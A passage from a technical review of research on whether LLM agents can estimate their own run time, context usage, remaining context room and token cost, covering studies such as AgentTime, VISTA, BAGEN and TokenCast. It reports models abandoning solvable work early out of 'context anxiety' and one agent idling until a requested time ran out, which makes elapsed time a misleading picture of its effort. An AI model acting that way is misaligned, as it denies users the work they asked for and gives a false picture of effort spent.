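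The last two columns show results for a simpler question, which asked which of two tasks would take longer. The models were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other and ordinary knowledge was enough to tell which. Garikaparthi therefore assembled 26 harder pairs. Five had nearly identical durations, ten paired tasks from different categories, and eleven were the counter-intuitive pairs described earlier, in which the difficulty label is misleading.

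GPT-5's low score on these eleven pairs is the study's most striking result, but it is not robust. Random guessing would score that low about 3% of the time, and the other three models scored 5 or 6, as expected from guessing. In four of the eleven pairs the two durations differed by less than 10%, and in one of those four the listed times support the answer marked wrong. The near-perfect results on random pairs matter at least as much in practice, since a scheduler mostly needs to tell long jobs from short ones.

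Models also misjudged elapsed time after finishing a task. GPT-5 estimated an average of 32 seconds for responses that had taken 19, which is closer than GPT-4o's fivefold overestimate. When asked which of two tasks took longer, models did not answer meaningfully better after completing both than they did beforehand.

Garikaparthi also gave the OpenAI models six longer jobs, such as building a web page and refactoring old code, with a command line, Python and a text editor. GPT-5 finished all six in 41 to 75 seconds each. Its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too high, and its recollections ranged from 0.4 to 28 times the actual time. GPT-4o failed four of its six jobs, each after about ten minutes. Garikaparthi describes forecasts for the longer jobs as 5 to 10 times off, but GPT-4o's forecasts for those four failed runs were between 0.4 and 2 times the actual time. Its recollections of the same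 runs were 5% of the actual time or less.

After GPT-5 received feedback on how far off it had been on one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. Part of this drop may have come from differences between the tasks used before and after the feedback.

### Longer tasks and newer agents

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a larger test with current models. It uses 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to research projects that can take an agent hours. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, all at maximum effort. Each agent forecast its time in one session and did the work in another, with no time limit.

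Errors in the table below are typical factors, so 2× means that an estimate was twice or half the true value.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Error of forecasts | 3.8× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Error of recollections without time cues | 5.4× | about 2.6× | about 2.6× |
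| Error in working for a requested time | 1.8× | 1.2× | 2.9× |

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, but these agents mostly overestimated it. To see whether forecasts at least grew with the length of the task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the equation

log(forecast) = α + β log(actual time) + error.

If β is 0, forecasts don't change with the actual time, and if it is 1, they rise in proportion to it. Sol and Fable both had a β of 0.89, and Astra had 1.12. Sol's main fault was that its forecasts were consistently about three times too long, which a harness could partly correct by dividing them by three.

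Forecasts were much worse in an earlier experiment in the same study, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to recreate programs from scratch. Each model's forecasts changed little from program to program (β was 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5). Opus's average forecast of 99 minutes was close to the actual average of 85, but only because its runs happened to last about that long. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. The wider range of tasks in the main test may explain much of the improvement there, rather than newer models having learned to forecast. It takes only general knowledge to predict that a research project will take longer than an exam question, but it is harder to predict which of two programming jobs will take longer.

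The agents distinguish their own speed from a person's. When the researchers asked how long a skilled professional would need, Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The agents may still overestimate their own times because they start from human durations and don't reduce them enough.

### Remembering how long a run took

For 23 of the tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long their finished runs had lasted. Sol's typical error was 7% when it could see the ordinary session, largely because it could read clues about the elapsed time. Every transcript the researchers examined contained clues such as "Finished in 2.34s", file dates or log entries, and many agents searched for them. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents'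 errors roughly doubled or more.

The same step also removed the models' encrypted reasoning. On an exam question, reasoning can be nearly all of the work, so this loss alone could make a run look much shorter or leave the agent with little basis for an estimate. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions. On the remaining tasks, where tool calls still showed some of the work done, the typical errors were 2.0× for Fable, 1.7× for Sol and 1.4× for Astra. A further condition that removed only the time clues would separate the two effects.

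Without time cues, Astra gave no number in 29 of 46 cases until the researchers asked again for a best guess. Sol always gave a number and was the least accurate.

In 200 earlier runs with Claude Code, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated with running time at 0.91, while the agents' own reports correlated at 0.86. In Codex, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.48. Counting events would therefore have ranked the runs by running time at least as well as the agents did, which is evidence against any special self-knowledge here.

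### Working for a set time and noticing that time has passed

Working for a requested duration is a separate skill from reporting how long a task took. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%, although all of them could check a clock. When asked to spend 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable only about twice as long. Most of the gap remained after the harnesses were swapped, so it is mainly due to the models.

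Astra's punctual runs did not always involve more work. The researchers could classify the transcripts of 49 punctual runs on agent tasks. Near the end of these runs, Astra was still making progress in 11 and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and gone to sleep until the time was up, so elapsed time alone would mislead a user who asked how long the agent worked.

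Time also passes between messages, when the model is not running. Cheng and colleagues found that 18 models made poor use of timestamps when deciding whether to look something up again. Models looked things up more often as conversations grew longer, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they use the number of turns as a rough substitute for elapsed time. Fewer than 4% of reasoning traces from Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect, and detailed rules with examples helped mainly the stronger reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini. Training small open models on people's preferences about when to check again produced large gains. Training can therefore fix at least part of the problem, but the harness still has to give the model the time.

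## Context usage and remaining room

An agent can't continue once its context window is full. Three quantities describe how close it is to that point. *Context usage* is the number of tokens in the current request. *Remaining room* is the limit minus context usage, where the limit is either the model's context window or a smaller budget that the harness sets. *Block size* is the number of tokens in one piece of the context, such as a message or the result of a tool call.

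Suppose an agent has used 115,000 tokens and is about to open a 20,000-token file. It can't tell from its usage alone whether the file will fit, because 115,000 tokens would leave plenty of room in a million-token window. If it also knows that its limit is 128,000, it can work out that 13,000 tokens remain and that it has to free at least 7,000. To choose what to remove, it needs to know the size of each block in its context, because removing one old search result of 9,000 tokens would free enough room, but removing a dozen short notes might not.

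The agent can keep a block, summarise it or archive it. Archiving moves the full text to a file and leaves a short pointer in the context, so that the agent can read the text again later. A summary also saves room, but whatever it leaves out is gone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that such irreversible choices can lead to failures, because it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. Putting off the choice until the window is almost full is also risky because, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), a model's reasoning often deteriorates before its context reaches the hard limit.

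### Judging the size of a transcript

Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, tested whether models can judge these sizes from the text alone. They took 29 real agent runs from LOCA-Bench, a set of long tasks involving things like email, spreadsheets and course schedules, and stopped each transcript where the agent first decided to archive something. They removed everything that displayed a token count and cut the transcripts to at most 100,000 tokens. Then they asked four models how many tokens the transcript contained, how many were in each of four sampled blocks, and which of two blocks was larger. They scored only pairs in which the larger block was less than twice the size of the smaller.

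The researchers also repeated the questions with a dashboard at the top of the transcript listing every block's size, age and status. The table gives results without and with the dashboard, and the errors are median relative errors.

| Model | Error on total size | Error on block size | Larger block identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 67% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.28 → 0.00 | 75% → 100% |
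| GLM-5 | 0.48 → 0.00 | 0.35 → 0.00 | 73% → 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 → 0.00 | 0.24 → 0.00 | 68% → 100% |

Relative error doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so 0.84 could mean that Sonnet's typical estimate was about a sixth of the true size or almost twice the true size. Either would be a serious mistake for an agent deciding whether another file will fit. The estimates also had almost no correlation with the true sizes, so a harness could not have corrected them by multiplying by a constant.

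The errors on total size disappeared with the dashboard, because the models only had to read the answer. Some of them apparently found it harder to compare two displayed numbers. Sonnet still chose the wrong block in 17% of pairs, though formatting may explain part of this, since it returned valid answers slightly less often than the others.

These results show no sign of privileged access. The 29 runs appear to come from the study's main experiment, in which Gemini 3 Flash was the agent, so the other three models were probably judging transcripts that Gemini had produced. Gemini's error on total size was 0.43 and DeepSeek's was 0.44, so having done the work seems to have given Gemini little or no advantage on that question.

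In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three newer models, asking each to estimate the length of the same 50 inputs. GPT-5.4 came closest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess low. On longer inputs, the guesses clustered on a few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400 tokens, which the researchers suspect come from token counts in the training data. The estimates improved when the researchers inserted a true count a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the input, and later counts helped more. We would expect this if the models started from the displayed count and guessed the rest.

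### Archiving without a map

Xu and colleagues built the dashboard as part of a system called VISTA, which also lets an agent archive and recover blocks. They ran it on all 75 LOCA-Bench tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of 128,000 tokens. The agent solved 38 tasks with the dashboard and 28 without it, although it could archive and recover blocks in both conditions. A standard agent with neither the dashboard nor the archive solved 17.

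Without the dashboard, the agent also moved text out of view into the archive more often and retrieved it less often. It archived text 255 times and went back to it 57 times, compared with 69 and 105 times with the dashboard.

Most of these results come from one run per task. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance would produce a gap of ten tasks about one time in ten. But removing the dashboard also lowered the scores on two other benchmarks, from 58.0% to 50.0% on research questions and from 73.3% to 68.5% on general assistant tasks. Because scores fell on all three benchmarks, the dashboard's benefit is probably real.

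To explain why an agent that can't see block sizes archives the wrong things, Xu and colleagues imagine a context with one large block the agent no longer needs and many small blocks it will need later. Suppose the large block has 20,000 tokens, the other 39 have 2,000 each, and the agent has to free 20,000 tokens. An agent that can see the sizes archives the large block and carries on.

An agent that picks blocks to archive at random has a one-in-four chance of finding the bulky one within ten picks. Otherwise, it frees the space by archiving ten blocks it needs. On average, it archives between eight and nine useful blocks. It then has to fetch them back, which fills the context again, or work without them. A warning that the context is too full doesn't help it choose, because the warning stays on after each small block it archives until it has freed enough space.

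Real models can estimate block sizes better than this. Their typical error of 24% to 37% on single blocks is easily small enough to distinguish 20,000 tokens from 2,000. The agent in the experiment may have been hindered more by a lack of information about its remaining room. If it couldn't tell whether space was short, it may have archived blocks unnecessarily. The dashboard also lists the age and status of each block, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sizes alone.

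How much a system like VISTA helps depends on how much text a task produces. When the LOCA-Bench tasks produced little text, the standard agent solved 84% of them and VISTA solved 87%. At the main setting, the standard agent solved 23% and VISTA solved 51%.

### Stopping too early

A wrong belief about remaining room can also make an agent stop before it has to. In a 2025 post about rebuilding its coding agent Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cognition reported that the model underestimated how many tokens it had left and wrapped up its work early, a behaviour the company called "context anxiety". The model behaved normally when Cognition gave it a larger nominal context window.

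This is a developer's observation, not a controlled experiment. Still, a larger nominal limit would have made no difference if the length of the conversation had been the cause, so Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been reacting to its estimate of the remaining room. That estimate may have come from a running count rather than the model's own tracking of its context, since Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two Claude models that receive such a count from Anthropic's service.

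Engineers at Anthropic saw the same model wrap up early as it approached what it took to be its limit. Shortening the conversation with a summary did not solve the problem, so they had to clear the context and start a new agent with notes from the previous one. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did not show this behaviour in the same harness, which made the resets unnecessary.

Opus 4.5 is not among the models that receive the running count, so it may have had no countdown to react to. It could also have been just as wrong about its remaining room but less likely to act on the error. Its behavior therefore doesn't show that it estimated its remaining room more accurately.

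### Tower of Hanoi

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers knew how long a complete answer had to be. They gave six models 270 puzzles with between 2 and 12 disks and obtained 1,585 usable responses. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

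Another language model then searched the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. Whether a single answer will fit within the output limit is a narrower problem than the one Cognition described in Devin, which arose as a long session filled the context window. A model with one problem need not have the other. Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted the term, gave up with such a statement in 11% of its failures, compared with 73% for Sonnet 3.7 and 66% for DeepSeek-R1.

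The researchers also asked each model how many tokens its answer had taken. Estimates were about 24% too high when the reasoning contained a statement of this kind and 19% too low when it did not. To separate the effect of anxiety from that of difficulty, the researchers used a regression that adjusts for the model and the number of disks:

accuracy = α + β × anxiety + model effect + disk effect + error.

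Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when a response showed context anxiety (estimated β = −0.153). In a similar regression on correct answers, those showing context anxiety were about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer.

Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that context anxiety arises partly because models overestimate how many tokens a task requires and then give up on problems they could have solved. The token estimates are weak evidence for this because the models made them after finishing, with the solution in front of them, and were instructed to count only the final answer and ignore the reasoning. This is like estimating the length of a finished summary, and it doesn't show how many tokens a model expected to need before it gave up.

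The overestimates could even result from models giving up. A model might stop halfway through a solution that would have taken 13,000 tokens, then report 13,000 when asked how many it used. That count would be twice the actual figure, even though it would be exactly right for the complete solution.

Some of the anxiety was also justified. A 12-disk solution has 4,095 moves at about 25 tokens each with the Claude tokenizers, or roughly 102,000 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000-token output limit of both Claude models. With the other tokenizers, the same solution needs about 53,000 tokens. That fits under every limit but leaves DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 less than 7,000 tokens for reasoning, if reasoning counts towards the limit. The study nevertheless reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, which would be less than one puzzle out of 30. A 10-disk solution takes only about 26,000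 tokens even for Claude, so it would have been wrong to say that it could not fit.

The link with accuracy is partly automatic, because an answer that breaks off is wrong whatever made the model stop. The link with length did not hold on a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid. Anxious responses were again less accurate, but the correct anxious responses were shorter than other correct responses. On 50 traces that people had also labelled, the automatic detection method missed 20% of the anxious ones and wrongly flagged 21% of the rest. The human labellers agreed with each other only moderately.

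### What the fine-tuning adds

The study's better causal evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed the training data, rather than comparing responses that already differed. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on correct reasoning from puzzles with even numbers of disks, leaving out any reasoning that showed context anxiety. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same amount of correct reasoning without removing those examples. They then tested both copies on puzzles with odd numbers of disks and on the grid task, neither of which was in the training data.

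| Test | Before training | Anxious examples removed | All correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |

The filtered training reduced the rate of detected anxiety from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven, which is good evidence that training can change the behaviour. Accuracy improved only slightly, by two more puzzles out of 30 with five disks and one more with seven. The clearest difference was with five disks, where the copy trained with anxious examples did much worse than the filtered copy. On the grid, the copy trained with anxious examples also showed most of the improvement, so removing those examples can't account for all of it.

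These results don't show that better token estimates caused the improvement, because Igbinedion and colleagues report no estimates from the fine-tuned model. The model may have learned to write out the moves without first estimating how many there would be. The filter may also have favoured reasoning that was better in other ways.

In a direct test, models would forecast the length of the solution before starting, and some would then receive its true length and their actual output limit. If mistaken forecasts make models give up, this information should keep them going when the answer fits within the limit, and the models with the highest forecasts should benefit most. *BAGEN* (2026) comes closer to this timing by asking agents partway through a task whether they can finish within a token limit, but it also shows them how many tokens each turn has used.

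### Current models managing their own context

*CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven current models can manage a growing context without seeing how full it is. Each model had one tool for replacing its history with a summary and another for replacing individual tool results with one-line notes. The harness displayed no token budget and only reminded the model to review its context after every 25 rounds of tool calls or 20,000 new tokens. The main sessions had a million-token window and ran for 101 to 115 user turns, mixing programming problems with facts the model had to remember.

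Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra typically summarised their history when it reached 50,000 to 80,000 tokens. Without the tools, the models' contexts grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens by the end of a session. Claude Fable 5.1 relied mainly on small cuts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 summarised in only one of its three sessions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never did. The models recalled the planted facts nearly perfectly with and without the tools, so the frequent summaries did little harm to memory.

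The three models that summarised regularly did so long before they ran short of room, but this doesn't mean they knew how much they had used. Their instructions told them to summarise after finishing a substantial piece of work, and Opus 5.5 did so at the end of an exercise or problem every time. The reminders also showed roughly how much their context had grown. An agent could follow both cues without knowing whether it had used 50,000 tokens or 80,000. That difference would hardly matter in a window of a million tokens, but it would matter much more to an agent with a tight limit and no natural break in its work.

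## Token use and cost of agent tasks

Context usage describes how full the window is at one moment. The bill for a task depends on *total token use*, the sum of the input and output tokens of every call. *Money cost* weights those tokens by price:

cost = Σ (p_in × new input + p_cache × cached input + p_out × output),

where the sum runs over all the calls. Output costs the most because the model has to generate it one token at a time. Cached input, which is text that the provider has already processed in an earlier call, costs the least. Bai and colleagues list OpenAI's prices for GPT-5 as $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output, so one output token costs as much as 80 cached ones.

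### Paying for the same text again

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each call adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500 and a tool returns 1,500. After 20 calls, the conversation is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has read 580,000 tokens in total because it re-reads the conversation on every call. After 40 calls, the conversation is 90,000 tokens long and the model has read 1,960,000. Counting each token only once would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of almost 12 after 20 calls and almost 22 after 40.

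If the first prompt has L tokens and each call adds g, the total input over n calls is

nL + g × n(n − 1) ÷ 2.

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so doubling the calls more than triples the input in this example. The costs below use GPT-5's prices and assume that the provider caches all repeated text.

| | 20 calls | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 48,000 | 88,000 |
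| Cached input | 532,000 | 1,872,000 |
| Output | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost without the cache discount | $0.83 | $2.65 |
| Cost with the discount | $0.23 | $0.54 |

Because of the discount, forgetting about re-reading causes a much smaller error in dollars than in tokens. Someone who made that mistake would price the 40 calls at $0.31, which is 43% too low. Most of the studies below score token counts, so a user who cares only about the bill might judge the same forecasts less harshly. Re-reading is still a large expense. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest part of the cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding runs.

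*TokenCast*, a forecasting program that works from the record of an agent's run, has a rule for this. It divides the run into segments and describes each one by its number of calls n, the amount g by which it lengthens the context, and a remainder b = C − nL. Here C is the segment's total token use and L is the length of the input when the segment begins. If segment B follows segment A, their calls and their context growth simply add up, but their remainders do not. The remainder for the two together is

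b = b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A.

The final term, n_B × g_A, counts the tokens used when each call in B re-reads what A added. In the 40-call example, each half has 20 calls, adds 40,000 tokens and leaves a remainder of 390,000. The second half does the same amount of new work as the first, but each of its 20 calls also re-reads the 40,000 tokens the first half added, for a total of 800,000. It therefore uses 1,390,000 tokens, compared with 590,000 for the first half.

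The same arithmetic makes long runs hard to forecast, because any mistake about the number of calls is multiplied by the length of the context. If an agent with 50,000 tokens of context needs five more calls than expected, the forecast will be at least 250,000 tokens too low.

### List prices and actual bills

A model can learn prices from its training data or read them in a prompt, but it can infer little about a bill from them without the token counts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on 11,872 questions from nine benchmarks. They defined a model's list price as the sum of its input and output prices per million tokens, and compared every pair of models on every benchmark. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price of $3.50, compared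 with $15.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but answering all the questions cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2.

Most of these reversals came from reasoning tokens. On one lottery problem, both models reached the right answer, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Excluding reasoning tokens from the costs reduced the number of reversals by 70%. In the most extreme example reported, Gemini cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a higher list price. This is weaker evidence because Haiku ran with extended thinking switched off. But Gemini also cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2 on the same benchmark, where both models used reasoning.

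When Chen and colleagues added agent tasks in a revised version in May 2026, the share of reversals rose to 32%. Agents differ in how many turns they take as well as in how much they reason, and one model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same query. Among coding agents, Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the gap remained on tasks that all the models solved.

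### Asking a coding agent for a quote

Bai and colleagues tested whether agents could forecast their own token use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, each with tests that check the repair. Eight models worked on every problem four times. In separate sessions, each model made three forecasts per problem. After inspecting the code, the agent had to divide the job into stages and estimate the input and output tokens for each stage without making the repair.

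Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output tokens had the highest correlation with actual use, at 0.39. Input was harder to forecast for every model except Kimi K2, whose input forecasts had a correlation of 0.38. All eight models guessed too low, especially for input, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual use rose into the millions of tokens.

We would expect this pattern if the agents forgot that each call sends the earlier conversation again. The prompt defines input as all the tokens sent to the model but doesn't mention this repetition. An agent that adds up the files it expects to read, stage by stage, will naturally count each file once. The study did not test this explanation, which can't be complete because the output forecasts were also too low.

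The prompt also included a worked example that ended with a forecast of 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. Without the example, most models no longer followed the instructions. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still did, but their correlations were only 0.12 to 0.21 and they underestimated by more. The example therefore didn't cause the bias, but it accounted for part of the accuracy because it gave the models a method and a plausible figure.

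SWE-bench Verified includes experts' ratings of how long each problem would take a professional developer. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.32 (Kendall's τ) with the agents' token use, which would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.48 if the data were normally distributed. The data are far from normal, so the conversion is rough. Still, the experts knew nothing about the agents and seem to have predicted which problems would take more tokens about as well as the agents did, which is no sign that the agents have privileged access to their own token use.

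Forecasting also uses tokens. A forecast cost more than twice as much as the task itself for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, 32% as much for Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2. Only the cheaper forecasts make sense as a routine step before a task, and even those can't give a user a firm price.

### How far chance limits a forecast

Some of the error is unavoidable because agents take different paths through the same task. Bai and colleagues report that runs on one problem could differ by a factor of up to 30. On average, an agent's most expensive run cost roughly twice as much as its cheapest, which is a better guide to an ordinary job.

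The square-root rule from the two-machine example applies here too. Even the best single forecast is off by a factor of 1.4 when two runs differ twofold, and by a factor of 5.5 when they differ 30-fold. Ordinary variation between runs therefore can't explain a forecast that is several times too low. It can't explain a consistent bias either, because a forecaster facing only random variation could aim for the middle of the range and miss high as often as low.

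It is harder to estimate how much chance lowers the correlations, partly because expensive problems also vary more in cost from run to run. With four runs per problem, researchers could forecast each run from the average of the other three, much as the earlier study of answer lengths used nine other answers to the same prompt. An agent whose own forecasts were nearly as accurate as these would have little room to improve.

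To measure the variation on single questions, Chen and colleagues had three models answer 60 competition maths problems six times each. The longest reasoning on a problem was on average 2.6 times as long as the shortest, and 9.7 times as long in the most extreme case. Six runs are more likely to include an outlier than the four Bai and colleagues used, so the 2.6 doesn't necessarily mean more variation than they found. The standard deviation averaged 29% of the mean, from which Chen and colleagues conclude that even a perfect predictor would be wrong by at least 29% on average. This slightly overstates the minimum error, because the average distance from the mean is smaller than the standard deviation. If the runs were normally distributed, the average error would be about 23%.

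Much of the extra token use in coding runs was wasteful. Accuracy was highest at intermediate cost, and in the expensive runs agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Agents also tended to use more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi K2. An agent would therefore have to predict when it will get stuck in order to forecast the cost of a job well.

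### Estimating again at every turn

An agent that can't predict trouble before starting a task might still notice it along the way. *BAGEN* tests this by asking for a new estimate at every turn. The researchers first recorded each agent's run without a budget. They then replayed the record up to each turn, told the same model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need to finish within a budget. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. The questions came after the original run, so answering them didn't affect how much that run used.

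The study tested five models in four settings: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, in which the agent answers questions by searching for information; SWE-bench problems; and a simulated warehouse business, where the budgets were for money, time and storage space.

For runs that succeeded, a range scored zero if it missed the true remaining amount R. Otherwise its score was

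max(0, 1 − width ÷ R),

so narrow ranges earned more. The share of ranges that contained the true value was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and setting. The token prompts asked for ranges as tight as possible and didn't specify a confidence level, so these figures can't be compared with a target such as 90%.

In all 20 combinations of model and setting, estimated ranges that missed the actual value were more often too low than too high. The agents may have been estimating what a run without mistakes or repairs would need. Forgetting to count re-read tokens can't explain the pattern, because *BAGEN* counts only the new tokens in each turn and the warehouse budgets don't involve tokens at all.

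On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

*BAGEN* concludes that doing a task well and estimating its cost well are separate abilities, and cites a correlation of about 0.35. But it is inconsistent about what this figure measures. The introduction describes it as the correlation between task success and the hit rate, which is the share of ranges that contained the true value. A later passage describes it as the correlation between task success and how well models predicted feasibility, and a third passage gives the same figure for hit rate and feasibility.

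Only the correlation between hit rate and feasibility can cover all 20 combinations, because the warehouse has no success rate. Recalculating it from the published results gives 0.33. Over the other 15 combinations, success has a correlation of about 0.44 with hit rate and 0.45 with feasibility. The reported 0.35 is therefore probably the correlation between the two kinds of estimate, which doesn't involve task success. The conclusion still holds for the stronger models, however. Without Qwen3-235B, which was the weakest model at the tasks and usually gave poor ranges too, the correlation between success and hit rate disappears (−0.06).

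### Stopping when the agent says "impossible"

A harness could use these answers to stop a run the first time the agent says the task is impossible. *BAGEN* calculates how much this would have saved on the recorded runs.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | Estimates of "impossible" during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
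| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

Stopping early would also have ended some runs that were going to succeed, lowering overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. For example, if 100 runs use a million tokens each and 60 succeed, the average is 1.67 million tokens per success. If early stopping saves 40% of the tokens on the failed runs but loses three successes, the average falls to 1.47 million. A company fixing minor bugs might accept fewer successes to save tokens, but one with an urgent repair probably would not.

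Real savings would be smaller, because the calculation leaves out the tokens needed to ask the question at every turn. The large savings are also hard to reconcile with the late alarms. GPT-5.2 would have stopped only 58% of its failed runs but saved 64% of the tokens used across all of them, which suggests that the runs it stopped were longer than average and were stopped early. A few long runs may account for much of the total. In Search-R1, where runs were short, early stopping saved almost nothing.

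Training improved the estimates, though mostly on the task used for training. In *BAGEN*, training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a simpler version of Sokoban raised its accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. The test had equal numbers of possible and impossible cases, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The untrained model was probably failing to give valid answers, and *BAGEN* attributes the improvement largely to learning the format.

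Ranges improved less, containing the true value in 10.5% of cases before training and 47% after training on examples followed by reinforcement learning. The 47% that *BAGEN* presents as a cap applies only to Sokoban and to ranges of moderate width. Training on ranges that extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true value raised coverage above 90%, but such a range is nearly useless when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens. Coverage reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for warehouse costs. Trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when moved to a different task, so they had apparently learned the resource use of one kind of task and not how to estimate in general.

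### A forecaster outside the agent

If agents had useful private knowledge of their future token use, their forecasts should beat those of an outside forecaster with the same record. *TokenCast* provides such a forecaster, which uses decision trees trained on past runs and makes no calls to a language model. The researchers collected 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks and compared *TokenCast* with several other methods, including asking the agent.

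The table shows average forecast errors on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens. "Constant" means always guessing the median from past runs. The first three columns cover forecasts of total use made before the run, and the last three cover forecasts of remaining use made as calls are completed.

| Model | Before: constant | Before: agent | Before: *TokenCast* | During: constant | During: agent | During: *TokenCast* |
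|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 | 130 | 126 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 | 133 | 122 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 | 151 | 132 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 | 177 | 158 | 106 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 | 198 | 173 | 124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 265 | 272 | 218 | 214 | 152 |

The forecasts the agents made before the run were 12% to 22% better than the constant guess, and three of the six agents beat *TokenCast*. This is respectable for a method that needs no training data, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the agents could inspect the code before answering and *TokenCast* could not.

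During the run, the agents improved on the constant guess by only 2% to 13%, while *TokenCast* improved on it by 30% to 54%. Averaged over all four sets of tasks, *TokenCast* was 2.2% worse than its strongest rival before the run and 27.8% better once calls had been completed. (The strongest rival was sometimes another prediction method and not the agent.)

At this stage, the most useful inputs to *TokenCast*'s predictions were the size of the last input, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls without progress, all of which are in the record of the run. Before a run, *TokenCast* did better by predicting the total directly than by adding up segments, but adding up segments gave smaller errors once it had data on how fast the context was growing.

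The agents' ranges were also too narrow. At the start of a task, ranges meant to contain the true total 90% of the time did so 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for *TokenCast*. Part of that gap arises because the researchers used separate tasks to widen *TokenCast*'s ranges until they covered enough cases, but did not adjust the agents' ranges. *TokenCast*'s ranges were about twice as wide, at 753,000 tokens against 354,000. A harness with records of past runs could widen an agent's ranges in the same way.

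The researchers also replayed 288 GPT-5.4 runs to see whether better forecasts would save tokens. Stopping rules based on *TokenCast* used 21.3% fewer tokens than fixed limits while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. That end could be a failure, so the replay doesn't show how many more problems the model would solve within a given token budget.

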